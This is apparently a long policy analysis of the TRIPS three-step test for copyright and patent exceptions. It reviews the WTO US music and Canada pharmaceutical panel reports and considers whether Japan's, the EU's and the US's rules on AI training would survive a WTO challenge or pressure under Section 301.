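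US law had two exceptions to this right. The older, the homestyle exemption, dated from 1976 and covered a business that turned on a radio or television of a kind commonly used in private homes. Congress had in mind a fast-food restaurant of 1,055 square feet (98 square metres) whose owner had connected a radio to four speakers in the ceiling.

Congress added the business exemption in 1998. It let restaurants and bars smaller than 3,750 square feet (348 square metres) and shops smaller than 2,000 square feet (186 square metres) play broadcast music on any equipment without paying. Larger businesses also qualified if they used no more than six loudspeakers, with at most four in one room, and met similar limits on televisions. The exemption did not cover CDs, tapes or live bands.

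The business exemption took effect on 26 January 1999. The EU, then called the European Communities in trade disputes, asked for consultations the same day. The three panellists included A.V. Ganesan, India's former TRIPS negotiator.

The United States accepted that both exemptions limited rights that Berne protects and relied on Article 13 to justify them. The EU replied that Article 13 applied only to the new rights created by TRIPS, so it could not justify exceptions to existing Berne rights. The panel found no support for this in the text. It also found that Berne's members had accepted minor exceptions to performance rights since at least 1948, when a conference report mentioned exceptions for religious ceremonies, military bands and education.

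The panel held that the EU had to show that US law cut into a protected right, and that the United States then had to prove that each exemption met all the conditions of Article 13. It treated these conditions as cumulative, so an exception that fails any one of them breaches TRIPS. Both governments agreed with this reading. The panel added that Article 13 "cannot have more than a narrow or limited operation".

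### Which cases are "certain" and "special"

The panel started from dictionary definitions. It read "certain" to mean that a law must define its exception clearly, without having to list every situation the exception covers. It read "special" to mean that the exception must also be narrow, both in the number of people it benefits and in its nature.

The EU argued that an exception must serve a legitimate public policy and that the American ones did not. The United States replied that each country may choose its own goals, and that its goals were to help small businesses and to stop the societies from using abusive tactics. The panel largely agreed with the United States. It refused to judge whether a policy was legitimate and used lawmakers' stated aims only as evidence of an exception's intended scope. Governments therefore do not have to defend their priorities at the WTO, but even an excellent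 reason for a broad exception does not help it pass this step.

The panel therefore looked at how many businesses each exemption covered:

| Share of US businesses within the size limits | Homestyle exemption (1995 estimate) | Business exemption, with the lower limits first proposed (1995 estimate) | Business exemption as passed (1999 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 16% | 65% | 70% |
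| Bars | 13.5% | 72% | 73% |
| Shops | 18% | 27% | 45% |

The 1995 estimates came from the Congressional Research Service, which works for Congress. The 1999 estimates came from Dun & Bradstreet, a data company that ASCAP had hired and that explained its method only vaguely, but the panel relied on them because they were consistent with the earlier study. Restaurant owners' figures did not contradict that study either. In their national association, 95% of fast-food members were under the limit, though only 36% of members with table service were.

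The United States wanted to exclude from the count businesses that played no music, used CDs or would turn off the radio if they had to pay. The panel refused and looked at how many businesses could use the exemption, because a bar that paid to play CDs could switch to the radio at any time to avoid the fee.

The panel also examined why Berne's members had created the right over loudspeakers. In 1948 they had listed restaurants and tea rooms among the places they wanted it to cover. Congress had therefore exempted a large share of the businesses the right was meant to reach. The panel could not see how that was a special case, and the business exemption failed the test.

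The homestyle exemption passed the three-step test. It covered fewer than a fifth of businesses in each category, and American courts had applied it fairly consistently for over twenty years. The EU complained that the meaning of "homestyle" kept changing as home equipment improved, but the panel replied that a law can be clear without technical specifications.

By then, however, the homestyle exemption hardly mattered, because both governments read the 1998 amendment as moving almost all music to the business exemption. That left the homestyle exemption with broadcasts of operas, musicals and similar works performed as drama. The panel left open whether new technology, such as internet transmission, might change its view.

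### When an exception conflicts with normal exploitation

The business exemption had already failed, but the panel examined the other conditions anyway, partly to give the governments a complete answer.

The United States argued that songwriters earned most of their money from radio and television stations and had never earned much from small bars. It estimated that licensing societies had licensed only 10.5% to 19% of restaurants, although about 74% played music. It reasoned that copyright owners could not lose a market they had barely tried to exploit.

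The panel decided that it had to judge each exclusive right separately. Income from broadcasting could not make up for losing the right over loudspeaker use, partly because different people may own the two rights.

The panel then asked what "normal" meant. The United States proposed looking at the markets a copyright owner would ordinarily expect to exploit. The panel accepted this as a measure of what is usual, but thought "normal" also referred to a standard. If existing practice alone determined what was normal, a government could make a use free before anyone charged for it, then argue that nobody expected income from it.

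The panel took its definition of normal exploitation from the preparatory work for the Stockholm conference. The term covers the ways in which copyright owners now earn significant revenue and those likely to acquire considerable economic or practical importance. The panel considered the present market and the near future, and declined to speculate further ahead. Both governments thought the relevant market was mainly that of the country with the exception, and the panel studied the American one.

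This reading protects markets that do not exist yet, but the panel also rejected the EU's broader claim that normal exploitation includes every use that brings the user an economic benefit, under which hardly any exception could survive. The panel said an exception conflicts with normal exploitation when exempt uses compete with the ways owners "normally extract economic value" from a right and deprive them of "significant or tangible commercial gains".

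The definition is partly circular because it uses "normally" to explain "normal". But in this case, free radio visibly competed with paid CDs. A restaurant owner could replace one with the other, and free radio would also lower what the societies could charge for recorded music. The United States could give only historical reasons for treating the two differently.

The United States' best evidence was a deal that the societies signed in 1995 with the NLBA, an association of bar owners. It freed members' bars smaller than 3,500 square feet from fees for broadcast music, much as Congress later did for everyone. The EU said that the societies signed it to avoid a worse law.

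The panel never saw the agreement, because the association considered it confidential. As far as the panel knew, small bars paid $30 a year for an "exemption licence", so the societies were still exercising their right, though at a low price. The societies could also renegotiate or end the deal, which they could not do with a statute. The distinction is sensible, though the deal suggests that the societies did not value these small bars highly.

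The panel concluded that the business exemption conflicted with normal exploitation. The homestyle exemption did not, because the panel had seen no evidence of licences for playing broadcast operas in bars, in the United States or elsewhere.

### How much loss is unreasonable

The panel assumed that every exception harms copyright owners to some degree, so some harm must be acceptable. It held that harm becomes unreasonable when an exception causes or could cause "an unreasonable loss of income to the copyright owner". This definition covers future income but does not specify how much loss is unreasonable.

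The United States calculated that European right holders lost between $294,113 and $586,332 a year in payments from ASCAP, and $122,000 from BMI. The EU calculated that all right holders together lost $53.65 million.

The EU's figure also covered non-Europeans, which explains part of the difference. The United States put Europeans' share of ASCAP's domestic payments at 5% to 13.7%. Applying that share to the EU's total gives roughly $2.7 million to $7.4 million, still several times the American figure.

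The rest comes from how the two sides made their estimates. The United States started from what the societies had actually paid out and reduced it step by step, which left out restaurants that had been playing music without a licence. The EU started from the number of exempt businesses, assumed that 30.5% of them played the radio, and multiplied the result by the societies' lowest fees. This assumed that every business playing the radio would pay, which no society could expect.

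The panel found both calculations relevant but did not choose between them. It said that potential losses of income mattered as well as actual ones, but did not say how large a loss would be unreasonable. The United States had to prove that its business exemption met the condition, and the panel found that it had not. Because the figures were so uncertain, the burden of proof probably decided the outcome. The panel again upheld the homestyle exemption, because the EU had not explicitly claimed that the 1998 version was causing any harm.

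The panel recommended that the United States bring the business exemption into line with TRIPS, but Congress has left it in the statute book.

### The patent version in the Canadian drugs case

TRIPS has a separate clause for patents, Article 30. Its negotiators took much of it from Berne but changed several words:

| | Berne, Article 9(2) | TRIPS, Article 13 | TRIPS, Article 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
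| Rights covered | Reproduction | Copyright in general | Patents |
| Permitted exceptions | Certain special cases | Certain special cases | Limited exceptions |
| Normal exploitation | No conflict | No conflict | No unreasonable conflict |
| Protected interests | The author's | The right holder's | The patent owner's, taking account of third parties' |

The EU challenged two Canadian patent exceptions for makers of generic drugs. The regulatory review exception allowed them to make and test a patented drug before the patent expired, but only to get government approval. The stockpiling exception allowed them to manufacture and store the drug during the last six months of the patent, so they could sell it the day the patent expired.

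Canada relied on Articles 7 and 8 of TRIPS, which mention public health and a balance of rights and obligations, and asked the panel to read Article 30 generously. India, a third party, also thought the case depended on the balance between the producers and users of knowledge, and supported both exceptions. The EU replied that the negotiators had already struck this balance in the agreement. The panel's report, the WTO's *Canada* (2000), comes close to the EU's position. The panel accepted that it had to keep these goals in mind but would not let a government use Article 30 to renegotiate the agreement's basic balance.

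The panel read "limited" strictly, as allowing only a small reduction of the patent owner's rights. Canada had argued that an exception was limited as long as only the owner could sell the drug to consumers before the patent expired. The panel disagreed because TRIPS also gives owners the right to stop others from making and using the invention. It also rejected the EU's method of counting the rights affected, since a very small act can affect every right without doing much damage.

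The stockpiling exception set no limit on quantity, so in the patent's last six months the owner had no protection against rivals making the drug. Without the exception, rivals could not build up stock until the patent expired, so the owner would keep the market to itself a little longer. The panel considered this extra time part of what a patent is for. That was a generous view of patents, since it protects sales made after the patent has ended. Because the panel found that the exception was not limited, it did not go on to weigh the interests of patients or generic companies in having the drugs sooner.

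The panel upheld the regulatory review exception. The exception allowed companies to do things that all five of the patent owner's rights would otherwise forbid, including making the large test batches that some regulators require. But the panel found it narrow because companies could do these things only to obtain approval and could make no commercial use of the finished drugs.

The panel acknowledged that considerable sums could be at stake in the regulatory review exception. Generic companies needed three to six and a half years to develop a product and get it approved, so without the exception the patent owner could have kept its monopoly for some of that time after the patent ended. The panel still found the exception "limited" because it judged that condition by how far the exception curtailed the owner's legal rights. It considered economic effects under the other two conditions, which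 the exception also met. UNCTAD's *Canada-Patent Protection of Pharmaceutical Products* (2020) summarises the panel as finding that regulatory review is consistent with TRIPS and stockpiling is not.

The two panels measured narrowness differently. The panel in the music case gave heavy weight to the number of businesses that could use an exception. The panel in the Canadian case looked at the effect on each patent and thought it irrelevant that the stockpiling exception did not affect other kinds of product. An exception for a small industry could look narrow by the first method and broad by the second. The music panel cited the Canadian report when it discussed legitimate interests, but noted that the two clauses are worded differently.

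### Criticism of the two reports

Law professor Dinwoodie gave the music report a mostly favourable early assessment in *The Development and Incorporation of International Norms*, calling the report a good beginning and finding signs that panels would be cautious and respect national choices.

Dinwoodie worries more about what panels might do next. Berne mostly recorded standards that countries already shared, and because it lacked effective enforcement, countries could adapt those standards to their own economies and cultures. Panels that interpret TRIPS too actively could reduce this variety, treat copyright questions too narrowly as trade questions, and stop countries from testing different solutions. Dinwoodie would rather see national courts develop common rules through private cross-border lawsuits. The concern seems fair because the music panel protected uses that were only likely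 to become important, which goes beyond recording what countries already do.

Others have objected to the panel's reading of the test. In 2008 a group of copyright scholars led by the Max Planck Institute in Munich published a declaration calling for a "balanced interpretation". They said that judges should weigh the three conditions together, so that failing one would not decide the case, and that the test does not require courts to read exceptions narrowly. They also wanted the public's interests to count alongside those of copyright owners.

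Their proposal would give governments more room to create exceptions, but the text makes it hard to accept in full. Article 13 joins its conditions with "and", so a country that let other considerations outweigh a conflict with normal exploitation would be ignoring one of them. The scholars' argument about narrowness is stronger. The panel inferred that exceptions must be narrow from the word "special" and the general tenor of the article, but the article doesn't specify what share of users is too many. The panel also had little reason to consider a looser reading, since neither government proposed one.

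The Canadian report attracted more hostility. Robert Howse, a trade lawyer, called it a dangerous precedent and thought the panel had neglected the public purposes TRIPS sets out. In *EC-Canada Patent Ruling Raises More Questions over DSU*, a press report from Geneva, Raghavan (2000) wrote that it raised troubling questions about how panels work. A second article, *Panel Narrows Public Policy Options* (Raghavan, 2000), reported that Canada had told the WTO it would comply fully but needed time.

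These critics have a strong point about stockpiling. Article 30 expressly mentions the interests of third parties, yet the panel rejected the stockpiling exception, which served those interests, without considering that part of the article. But the panel upheld the regulatory review exception, which matters more to generic companies because approval takes years and stockpiling takes months.

### What the reports count for in later cases

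A panel report binds only the governments in the dispute. A three-quarters majority of WTO members can adopt an interpretation that binds all of them, but has not done so for the three-step test. In 1996 the Appellate Body said that adopted reports create legitimate expectations and that later panels should take them into account where relevant. A government can ask a panel to depart from an earlier report, and the panel can do so if it explains why.

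In practice, panels rely heavily on each other's work. The music panel held that potential effects count, a rule it took partly from old cases about trade in goods, but it warned against applying such ideas to TRIPS carelessly.

In 2005 a panel applied the TRIPS clause on trademark exceptions, which also uses the word "limited", to the EU's rules on protected place names for food. It agreed with the Canadian panel that the word allows only a small reduction of the owner's rights, but still upheld the EU's exception.

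## Does the three-step test limit national exceptions for AI training?

No WTO panel has applied the three-step test to AI training, but some copyright owners and scholars think the test makes the broadest national exceptions unlawful. If they are right, governments could close part of the gap between national copyright rules by enforcing a treaty they signed thirty years ago. Other scholars doubt that the test applies to the copies developers make.

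### The argument that broad exceptions already break the rules

In *Five Problems with Foreign Government AI Copyright Proposals*, the Copyright Alliance, an American lobby group for copyright owners, argues that an exception for all text and data mining fails every condition of the test. The Alliance says such an exception is not a special case, because it authorises mass copying for any purpose. It says the exception conflicts with normal exploitation because owners already sell training licences and have signed thousands of agreements with AI companies since the end of 2022. It also says the exception prejudices owners because they lose control of their works and then have to compete with the models.

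The licensing deals are the best of this evidence. The Alliance also cites an estimate that collective licensing earns more than $16 billion a year worldwide, but that figure appears to cover collective licensing of every kind, including the fees bars pay for music, so it is weak evidence about AI. Its other figure is a forecast that the market for AI training data will exceed $11 billion within a decade. A forecast may still count, because the music panel was willing to protect markets that were only likely to become important.

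*The three-step test in international copyright*, an article in the American Business Law Journal, goes further and identifies three markets that training can harm, according to Wolters Kluwer's summary, *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room*. The first is the market for training licences. The second is the market for an original work, when a model reproduces it or something very close to it. The third is the wider market for human work, where demand may fall if models produce enough songs or novels that copy nobody's expression but serve the audience just as well. Judge Chhabria raised this possibility, known as market dilution, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, writing that "indirect substitution is still substitution".

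The article treats dilution as a conflict with normal exploitation. It suggests that a panel consider whether AI output serves the same purpose as the human works, whether users treat the two as interchangeable, and whether demand for the human works is falling or foreseeably will. The evidence so far is thin. The summary cites Amazon, which restricted self-publishing on Kindle after a flood of AI-generated books. This shows that supply jumped, but not that readers bought fewer books by people.

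The article would still allow much training. Non-commercial research could go ahead freely, as could training with reliable safeguards against output that replaces the originals. Most commercial training would require a levy. Developers would need the author's permission to use datasets made for AI training, or to build models whose output adds little to the originals and competes with them at scale. A general-purpose model is hard to place in this scheme, because one training run can produce a system that writes both software and romance novels.

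Martin Senftleben, a copyright professor in Amsterdam, rejects the dilution argument in *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?* (2025). He argues that the test protects the normal exploitation of "the work", so an owner must show harm to the market for a particular work. Copyright has never let authors stop others from using their ideas or style, and TRIPS excludes ideas from protection. A crime writer therefore never had an exclusive market in crime novels of a familiar type. If a model reproduces protected passages, the owner can sue over that output without relying on the three-step test.

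Senftleben also warns that the argument could hurt the authors it is meant to help. A conflict with normal exploitation would rule out the exception altogether and leave only licensing. Developers could then train on open-access material and a few large catalogues, and their models could still imitate a wide range of writers. Authors outside those catalogues would face the same competition and receive no payment.

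That is a good reason for legislators to be careful, but a panel could not give it much weight. The textual argument is stronger. In the music case the exempt use itself, free radio, competed with paid CDs, whereas in AI training the exempt use is the copying, and dilution comes later, from the model's output. Lost fees for the copying fit the panel's definition much better than dilution does. A government bringing a case would probably rely on lost licence fees and offer dilution as supporting evidence.

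### Whether training copies count as reproductions

Senftleben's *Text and Data Mining, Generative AI, and the Copyright Three-Step Test* (2026) argues that a copy made for data mining is better read as not being a "reproduction" in the treaty's sense. The test limits exceptions to authors' exclusive rights, so on this reading a country would need no exception to allow such copies, and the test would matter only where national or regional law brings it in.

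Berne never defines reproduction. At the 1996 conference that produced the WIPO Copyright Treaty, a draft article would have counted temporary copies as reproductions, including those a computer makes when it displays a web page. Denmark, Norway and Sweden replied that such copies were not reproductions. Switzerland, Australia and the African delegations took similar positions, and the conference dropped the article. The general rules on interpreting treaties allow a panel to consult such records when a text is ambiguous. Senftleben sees copying for data mining as another new category of copying, since nobody reads the copies and they serve only as material for analysis. Japan's exception reflects the same idea.

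Senftleben accepts that the analogy is imperfect, because data mining often needs a stable collection of works and the 1996 debate was about fleeting copies. The same conference adopted a statement that storing a protected work in digital form in an electronic medium is a reproduction. The statement passed by 51 votes to 5 with 30 abstentions, so it carries less authority than a consensus would. But it describes fairly closely what a developer does when saving web pages to disk. Rosati, replying to Senftleben in The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don't allow all unlicensed AI development* (2025), insists that every copy counts, however briefly it lasts.

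A panel would probably treat building a dataset as reproduction and apply the three-step test. Senftleben's argument is more likely to succeed for the momentary copies that processors make during training, but a developer usually needs a dataset first. The argument also would not help the EU in its own courts, because the EU's copyright directive expressly applies the three-step test to its data-mining exceptions.

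### Japan's exception before a panel

If a government complained about Japan's Article 30-4 on behalf of its publishers and the panel followed the music report, Japan would have to prove that its exception meets each condition of the three-step test.

Japan could argue that its rule against "enjoying" a work defines the exception clearly enough. The complainant would focus on the word "special", because any company can use Article 30-4, for any kind of work and for profit. Japan might reply that only a handful of firms train large models, but the music panel counted all the businesses that could use an exemption, not just those that did. Wolters Kluwer's *From TRIPS to Training Data* finds that a broad reading of the Japanese exception is hard to reconcile with this condition.

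Japan could argue, as the United States could not, that its exception takes away nothing the reproduction right was supposed to secure. Congress had exempted most of the restaurants that the loudspeaker right was meant to reach. But the governments that adopted the reproduction right in 1967 had photocopiers in mind, and they can hardly have expected authors to charge for statistical analysis. The complainant would answer that the drafters wrote "in any manner or form" precisely to cover copying they could not foresee, and a panel could accept either argument.

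To show a conflict with normal exploitation, the complainant would point to existing licences. Rosati's reply to Senftleben lists agreements between OpenAI or Microsoft and news publishers such as Axel Springer and the Financial Times, along with generative AI licences from collecting societies. These examples are mostly European and American, while the music panel studied the market of the country whose law was at issue. In a case against Japan, the complainant would need evidence that owners sell training licences there, or plausibly would if the law did not make them unnecessary. The lack of a Japanese market would not be a defence, because the music panel rejected the same argument about unlicensed restaurants.

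Japan's best reply is its own officials' reading of the exception. Rosati reports that they think it does not cover copying a database for AI training when licences for data analysis are on the market. The complainant would object that official guidance is weaker than a statute, and that much training data consists of ordinary web pages and books that nobody sells as databases.

The last condition is the hardest for Japan because owners receive no payment under Article 30-4 and cannot object. The article forbids unreasonable prejudice to the owner, in words close to the treaty's, but a panel would want to know how Japanese courts apply them. Without a body of rulings, Japan would have to prove that future losses will be modest. The United States failed to prove something similar in the music case, where neither side had reliable figures.

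### The EU's opt-out exception

The EU would be in an awkward position, since it won the music case by arguing for narrow exceptions. It would point out that Article 4 of its copyright directive covers only lawfully accessed works whose owners have not reserved their rights. This may not help it meet the first condition, because an opt-out reduces the number of works available but not the number of potential users, and the music panel looked mainly at users.

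The opt-out matters more to normal exploitation. Senftleben argues that it prevents any conflict from arising, because an owner who wants to sell training licences can reserve the rights and sell them. The music report gives this some support, because the panel thought it mattered that the licensing societies could end their cheap deal with bar owners. Owners in the EU can likewise end the free use of their works at any time, at least for the future.

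Opponents say this power has little effect in practice. The market-dilution article argues that individual authors struggle with the technical side, that a reservation cannot affect works already in a training set, and that authors usually cannot check whether developers abroad complied. It also cites a report by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, that the AI search company Perplexity used undeclared crawlers to get around robots.txt. The EU could answer that such a company breaks EU law, so its conduct is weak evidence of how broad the exception is. The Copyright Alliance raises the stronger objection that a developer may collect a novel from a licensee's website or a pirate copy, where the author's reservation does not appear.

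The EU would also cite the AI Act as evidence. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) describes the Act's copyright duties as an attempt to make the opt-out work in practice. However, the published summary of training content may not let a novelist find out what happened to a particular book.

The EU would argue that the opt-out prevents unreasonable prejudice because anyone who can refuse can also charge for permission. That is realistic for a newspaper group, but if an individual author opts out, developers may do without the book. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The TDM Opt-Out in the EU* (2025) calls the opt-out a lose-lose arrangement because developers lose material and authors gain no income. Authors who do not opt out are also paid nothing.

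A complainant could also claim that the EU's opt-out breaches Berne's ban on formalities, and passing the three-step test would not defeat that claim. Both the Copyright Alliance and the market-dilution article say the opt-out is a formality in practice, because an author who does nothing loses control over copying. The EU would reply that copyright arises without any reservation, and that reserving rights affects only whether one exception applies. Oddly, a successful claim could leave authors worse off, because the EU could cure the breach by abolishing the opt-out and keeping the exception, provided the exception passed the three-step test without it.

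### American fair use

Fair use has difficulty meeting the test's requirement that exceptions cover only "certain" cases, because American courts have not applied it to AI training with the consistency that helped the homestyle exemption pass. The United States would reply that each judgment concerns one particular use, so nothing broad is ever exempt. South Korea has guarded against the charge of uncertainty by writing the three-step test into its fair use clause.

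A careful complainant would probably wait before challenging US fair use at the WTO. Members are responsible for their courts' rulings as well as their legislation, so a Supreme Court ruling that training is generally fair use would give a complainant something definite to challenge. For now, it would have to challenge a doctrine that sometimes favours copyright owners, as the ruling against ROSS Intelligence showed.

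The fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market, resembles the test's second condition. The market-dilution article therefore argues that fair use is better placed than EU law to meet the test, as long as judges take licensing markets and substitution seriously. But a court can find that a highly transformative purpose outweighs harm to the market, whereas an exception fails the three-step test once a panel finds that it conflicts with normal exploitation.

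American judges also disagree about whether to count lost licence fees. In the ROSS trial ruling, Judge Bibas counted the effect on a potential market for AI training data. The California judges refused to count lost training fees, and the judge in *Kadrey* considered counting them circular, since every unpaid use deprives the owner of a possible fee. The music panel faced a similar circularity and resolved it partly in the owners' favour, by asking which uses were likely to become economically important. With so many training licences now on sale, a panel might well side with Judge Bibas.

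The burden of proof could also change the result. Meta won partly because there was little evidence of harm, but before a panel that lack of evidence would count against the United States, which would have to prove that the exception satisfied the test.

The complainant might cite Anthropic's settlement in *Bartz*, which the market-dilution article treats as a price for training data. The settlement is a poor guide to that price because the judge had faulted only the pirated library, not the training. The United States could cite the judge's ruling to show that fair use has limits. It could also point to filters that stop models from reproducing protected works. Sag (2026) argues in *Copyright's Jagged Frontier* that companies that monitor and filter output this way will strengthen their fair use defence and lay the foundation for a licensing industry like YouTube's Content ID, which identifies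 copyrighted material in uploaded videos.

Commentators who have run these laws through the test reach opposite results. The Columbia Undergraduate Law Review's *Scraping By*, a student publication, ranks the EU's law first, where the market-dilution article prefers fair use:

| Assessment | Japan | EU opt-out | US fair use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-dilution article | Not assessed in the summary | Fails | Better placed, depending on the courts |
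| Columbia Undergraduate Law Review | Fails | Strongest case for compliance | Fails |
| Senftleben | Test may not apply | Test may not apply; opt-out would satisfy it | Test may not apply |
| *From TRIPS to Training Data* | Doubtful on "special cases" | Open | Not assessed |

Much of the disagreement is about whether an opt-out protects authors or burdens them. The music report cannot settle this because neither American exemption had an opt-out.

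### Whether payment could save an exception

India's proposed compulsory licence and the payment scheme in the European Parliament's March 2026 resolution would both make developers pay for training.

The Stockholm committee's reasoning about photocopies implies that payment can help an exception meet only the third condition of the test. Senftleben relies on this reasoning to argue for a levy, which a country could charge developers either when they train a model or when they put it on the market. Collecting societies would distribute the money. The levy would also make AI output more expensive, which would help human authors compete on price.

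Rosati objects that copyright is a right to refuse, so payment without control does not remove the prejudice. This is hard to reconcile with the Stockholm record, in which the committee accepted copying without consent in return for fair payment. Rosati also argues that authors who cannot refuse are badly placed to bargain over the rate, which is a fair warning about how such schemes might work.

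India's plan would therefore depend on the second condition, which paying royalties does not help it meet. The more training licences owners sell voluntarily, the easier it is to argue that a compulsory licence takes over a normal market. India would have to show that no such market is likely to develop for most of the works the plan covers, because a developer cannot negotiate with millions of separate authors. That argument is plausible for blog posts but weak for newspaper archives. Excluding works already available under licence would make the plan safer, but developers would get fewer of the works they want.

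### Convergence without a ruling

If national laws are converging anyway, as Sag and Yu argue, a WTO case looks less necessary. They describe an equilibrium in which countries accept that training can be socially valuable and may not inherently harm owners' legitimate interests. Their survey includes the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Israel, China and the United Arab Emirates. The common ground is "nonexpressive use", copying that does not communicate the work's expression to anyone. Lawyers developed the idea for earlier technologies such as search engines, and Sag and Yu trace its extension to AI.

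A newer and less encouraging count, Cullen International's *Global trends in copyright and AI* (2026), compared 14 jurisdictions in July and found that only the EU, Japan, Singapore and the United States explicitly allow the use of copyrighted material for training. Including the United States is generous, since its courts are divided. In March 2026, the British government shelved the broad exception it had been promoting.

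Convergence could matter to a panel as well as to legislators. Under the general rules of treaty interpretation, a panel may consider how governments apply a treaty if their practice shows that they agree on its meaning. Four of fourteen jurisdictions fall well short of agreement among 166 members. Sag and Yu also say that licensing deals could upset the equilibrium, and those deals would be a complainant's best evidence on normal exploitation.

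The treaties also affect national laws indirectly, when those laws refer to them. According to the consumer group Euroconsumers (2026), Italy's AI law of September 2025 permits text and data mining by AI systems, including generative ones, "without prejudice to" the Berne Convention. The group reads this as confirming the existing exceptions and their limits. Such wording gives judges a reason to read an exception narrowly, but it leaves them to decide what Berne requires.

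### What a ruling would leave unchanged

Even a clear ruling against Japan would bring national laws only a little closer together. Japan could comply by adding an opt-out, charging a levy, or limiting its exception to research, each of which would produce a different law. A developer could also move its copying to Singapore, which would have no duty to change its law until it lost a case of its own.

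If Japan won, other governments would know they could safely adopt its exception. But TRIPS sets only a minimum standard of protection, so Australia could keep refusing to adopt one. The case could settle how broad an exception may be, but national rules would still differ.

A ruling on the three-step test would also not affect the safety of frontier models. A developer that licensed every page it copied could train a model with dangerous capabilities and take no precautions while fully complying with TRIPS.

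### The TRIPS Council so far

No WTO member appears to have challenged another's rules on AI training, threatened a dispute over them, or formally asked the TRIPS Council, where members discuss the agreement, to examine them. Colombia came closest in June 2025. According to Newswings' *WTO Members explore technology transfer case studies, patent information, trade-related IP data*, it was considering a ministerial decision to make patent disclosures publicly accessible and permit AI training on them, and suggested that the discussion might extend to copyrighted works. Colombia was asking for more access to training data, not complaining that another country allowed too much.

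The Council later took up other subjects. In November 2025 members discussed technology transfer, digital public infrastructure and the lessons of the pandemic, according to the WTO's *TRIPS Council explores technology transfer, pandemic preparedness, digital infrastructure* (2025). The main items in April 2026 were technology transfer, the digitalization of intellectual property offices and non-violation complaints, according to SUFE's *TRIPS Council considers technology transfer, digitalization and non-violation complaints* (2026). Non-violation complaints challenge measures that break no rule. Critics of copyright exceptions may now be able to use them, since *The TRIPS NVC Moratorium Lapsed. That's the Real Story* reports that the ban on such complaints has ended.

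Scholars have asked for more than this for years. *TRIPS Meets Big Data* (2021) suggested that the WTO consider how data-mining exceptions fit with Article 13. *From TRIPS to Training Data* proposes that the Council open a formal work programme before the first dispute, so that members can develop a shared reading of the test while negotiation is still possible. The Council looks unlikely to do so soon. The South Centre's *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) describes some members as regularly reluctant to engage on intellectual property in the Council. In December 2025 the WTO's General Council could not decide on any of the TRIPS issues before it.

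The EU prefers to discuss generative AI and copyright at WIPO. In a statement published by the Council of the EU, it told WIPO's copyright committee that WIPO already provides a global forum for these questions. But in a text on education and research posted by the Austrian Parliament, the EU said it could not support work towards legally binding instruments. Britain and the EU have discussed AI and copyright in their joint trade committee, but the UK government's minutes, *The 5th Trade Specialised Committee on Intellectual Property*, record an exchange of policy updates and no complaint.

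The governments most able to bring a WTO case have reasons not to. The United States would struggle to argue that Japan's unlicensed training conflicts with normal exploitation while American companies defend the same conduct as fair use. The EU would invite a counter-complaint about its opt-out. Copyright owners can sue developers directly and seek damages for past copying, which the WTO cannot award. In March 2026, Universal Music Group and two other music companies sued Anthropic for $3.1 billion.

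## The case for bilateral pressure: tariffs, watch lists and trade deals

On 27 June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, a levy on the revenue of large online companies, most of them American. Two days later, the day before the first payments were due, Canada's government said it would scrap the tax. A WTO complaint would have taken at least 29 months to result in a penalty.

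Speed is the main argument for bilateral pressure. A government with a large market picks one trading partner and one law, threatens to make access to its market more expensive, and drops the threat if the law changes. It doesn't need consensus among 166 WTO members or a panel's interpretation of the three-step test. It also doesn't risk a counter-complaint against its own copyright law, as it would at the WTO.

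Supporters add that polite negotiation has a poor record. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) cites two long rounds of EU-US talks that failed. ITIF is a Washington think tank that favours the technology industry.

The economists Thomas Bayard and Kimberly Ann Elliott studied 72 cases of American pressure under Section 301 from the 1970s to the early 1990s and judged about half of them at least partly successful. The United States did better against countries that depended heavily on its market. That is a respectable rate for changing another country's policy, though few of these cases required anything as difficult as a new copyright law.

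### How Section 301 works

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 gives the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) the power to act. A company or industry group can petition the office, which has 45 days to decide whether to investigate. The office can also open a case itself after taking advice from a committee of government departments, as USTR (2026) explains in its notice of a case against Germany over drug prices. Once it opens a case, it must ask the foreign government for consultations. It also invites written comments and holds a hearing.

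USTR normally has twelve months to reach a finding. It must in principle act if the foreign government has broken a trade agreement, but it may choose whether to act if the practice is only "unreasonable" or "discriminatory" and burdens American commerce. It can impose tariffs, restrict or charge fees on foreign services, withdraw trade benefits, or accept a settlement. The measures lapse after four years unless an industry that benefits from them asks for an extension, and USTR can renew them repeatedly.

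The word "unreasonable" covers practices that break no treaty. The statute specifies that a country can fail to protect intellectual property adequately even if it complies with TRIPS. USTR could therefore treat Japan's exception for AI training as unreasonable without showing that it fails the three-step test. It could also call a foreign law unreasonable for making American developers pay too much for training data. American importers can challenge the tariffs in American courts, but the courts have given USTR broad discretion, and the targeted government's only real answer is to retaliate.

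### How Special 301 works

Congress added Special 301 in 1988 because copyright and patent owners wanted a regular review rather than relying on individual petitions. Every winter USTR asks the public which countries protect intellectual property badly. It then holds a hearing and publishes a report around the end of April.

USTR names the worst offenders Priority Foreign Countries. It must normally open a Section 301 investigation of such a country within thirty days, unless this would harm American economic interests, and must finish it in six to nine months. USTR has rarely used this category. In 1989 it created two milder ones, the Priority Watch List and the Watch List, which carry no automatic penalty. In its 2025 report, USTR put eight countries on the Priority Watch List, including China, India and Indonesia, and eighteen on the Watch List.

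A place on a watch list does a country little harm by itself. It is a sign to investors and officials that a dispute may follow, and it gives American negotiators a ready list of demands. India has been near the top since 1989, and its patent law still contains the rule American companies most dislike, which restricts patents on new forms of known drugs.

### South Korea, Brazil and China

South Korea is the best case for bilateral pressure. Its 1957 copyright act gave foreign authors almost no protection unless they published first in Korea. USTR opened a Section 301 investigation in November 1985, and the two governments had a deal by the following summer. A new copyright act and a separate law on computer programs took effect in July 1987, along with patents on medicines and chemicals. This took about twenty months, while the TRIPS negotiators were still arguing over what their mandate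 covered. The Korean laws also lasted, and Korea later built large software, film and music industries that gave it its own reasons to keep them.

The deal gave American owners some protection for older works and inventions that European owners did not get. The European Community responded by suspending Korea's tariff preferences. The most-favoured-nation rule in TRIPS now forbids this kind of favouritism.

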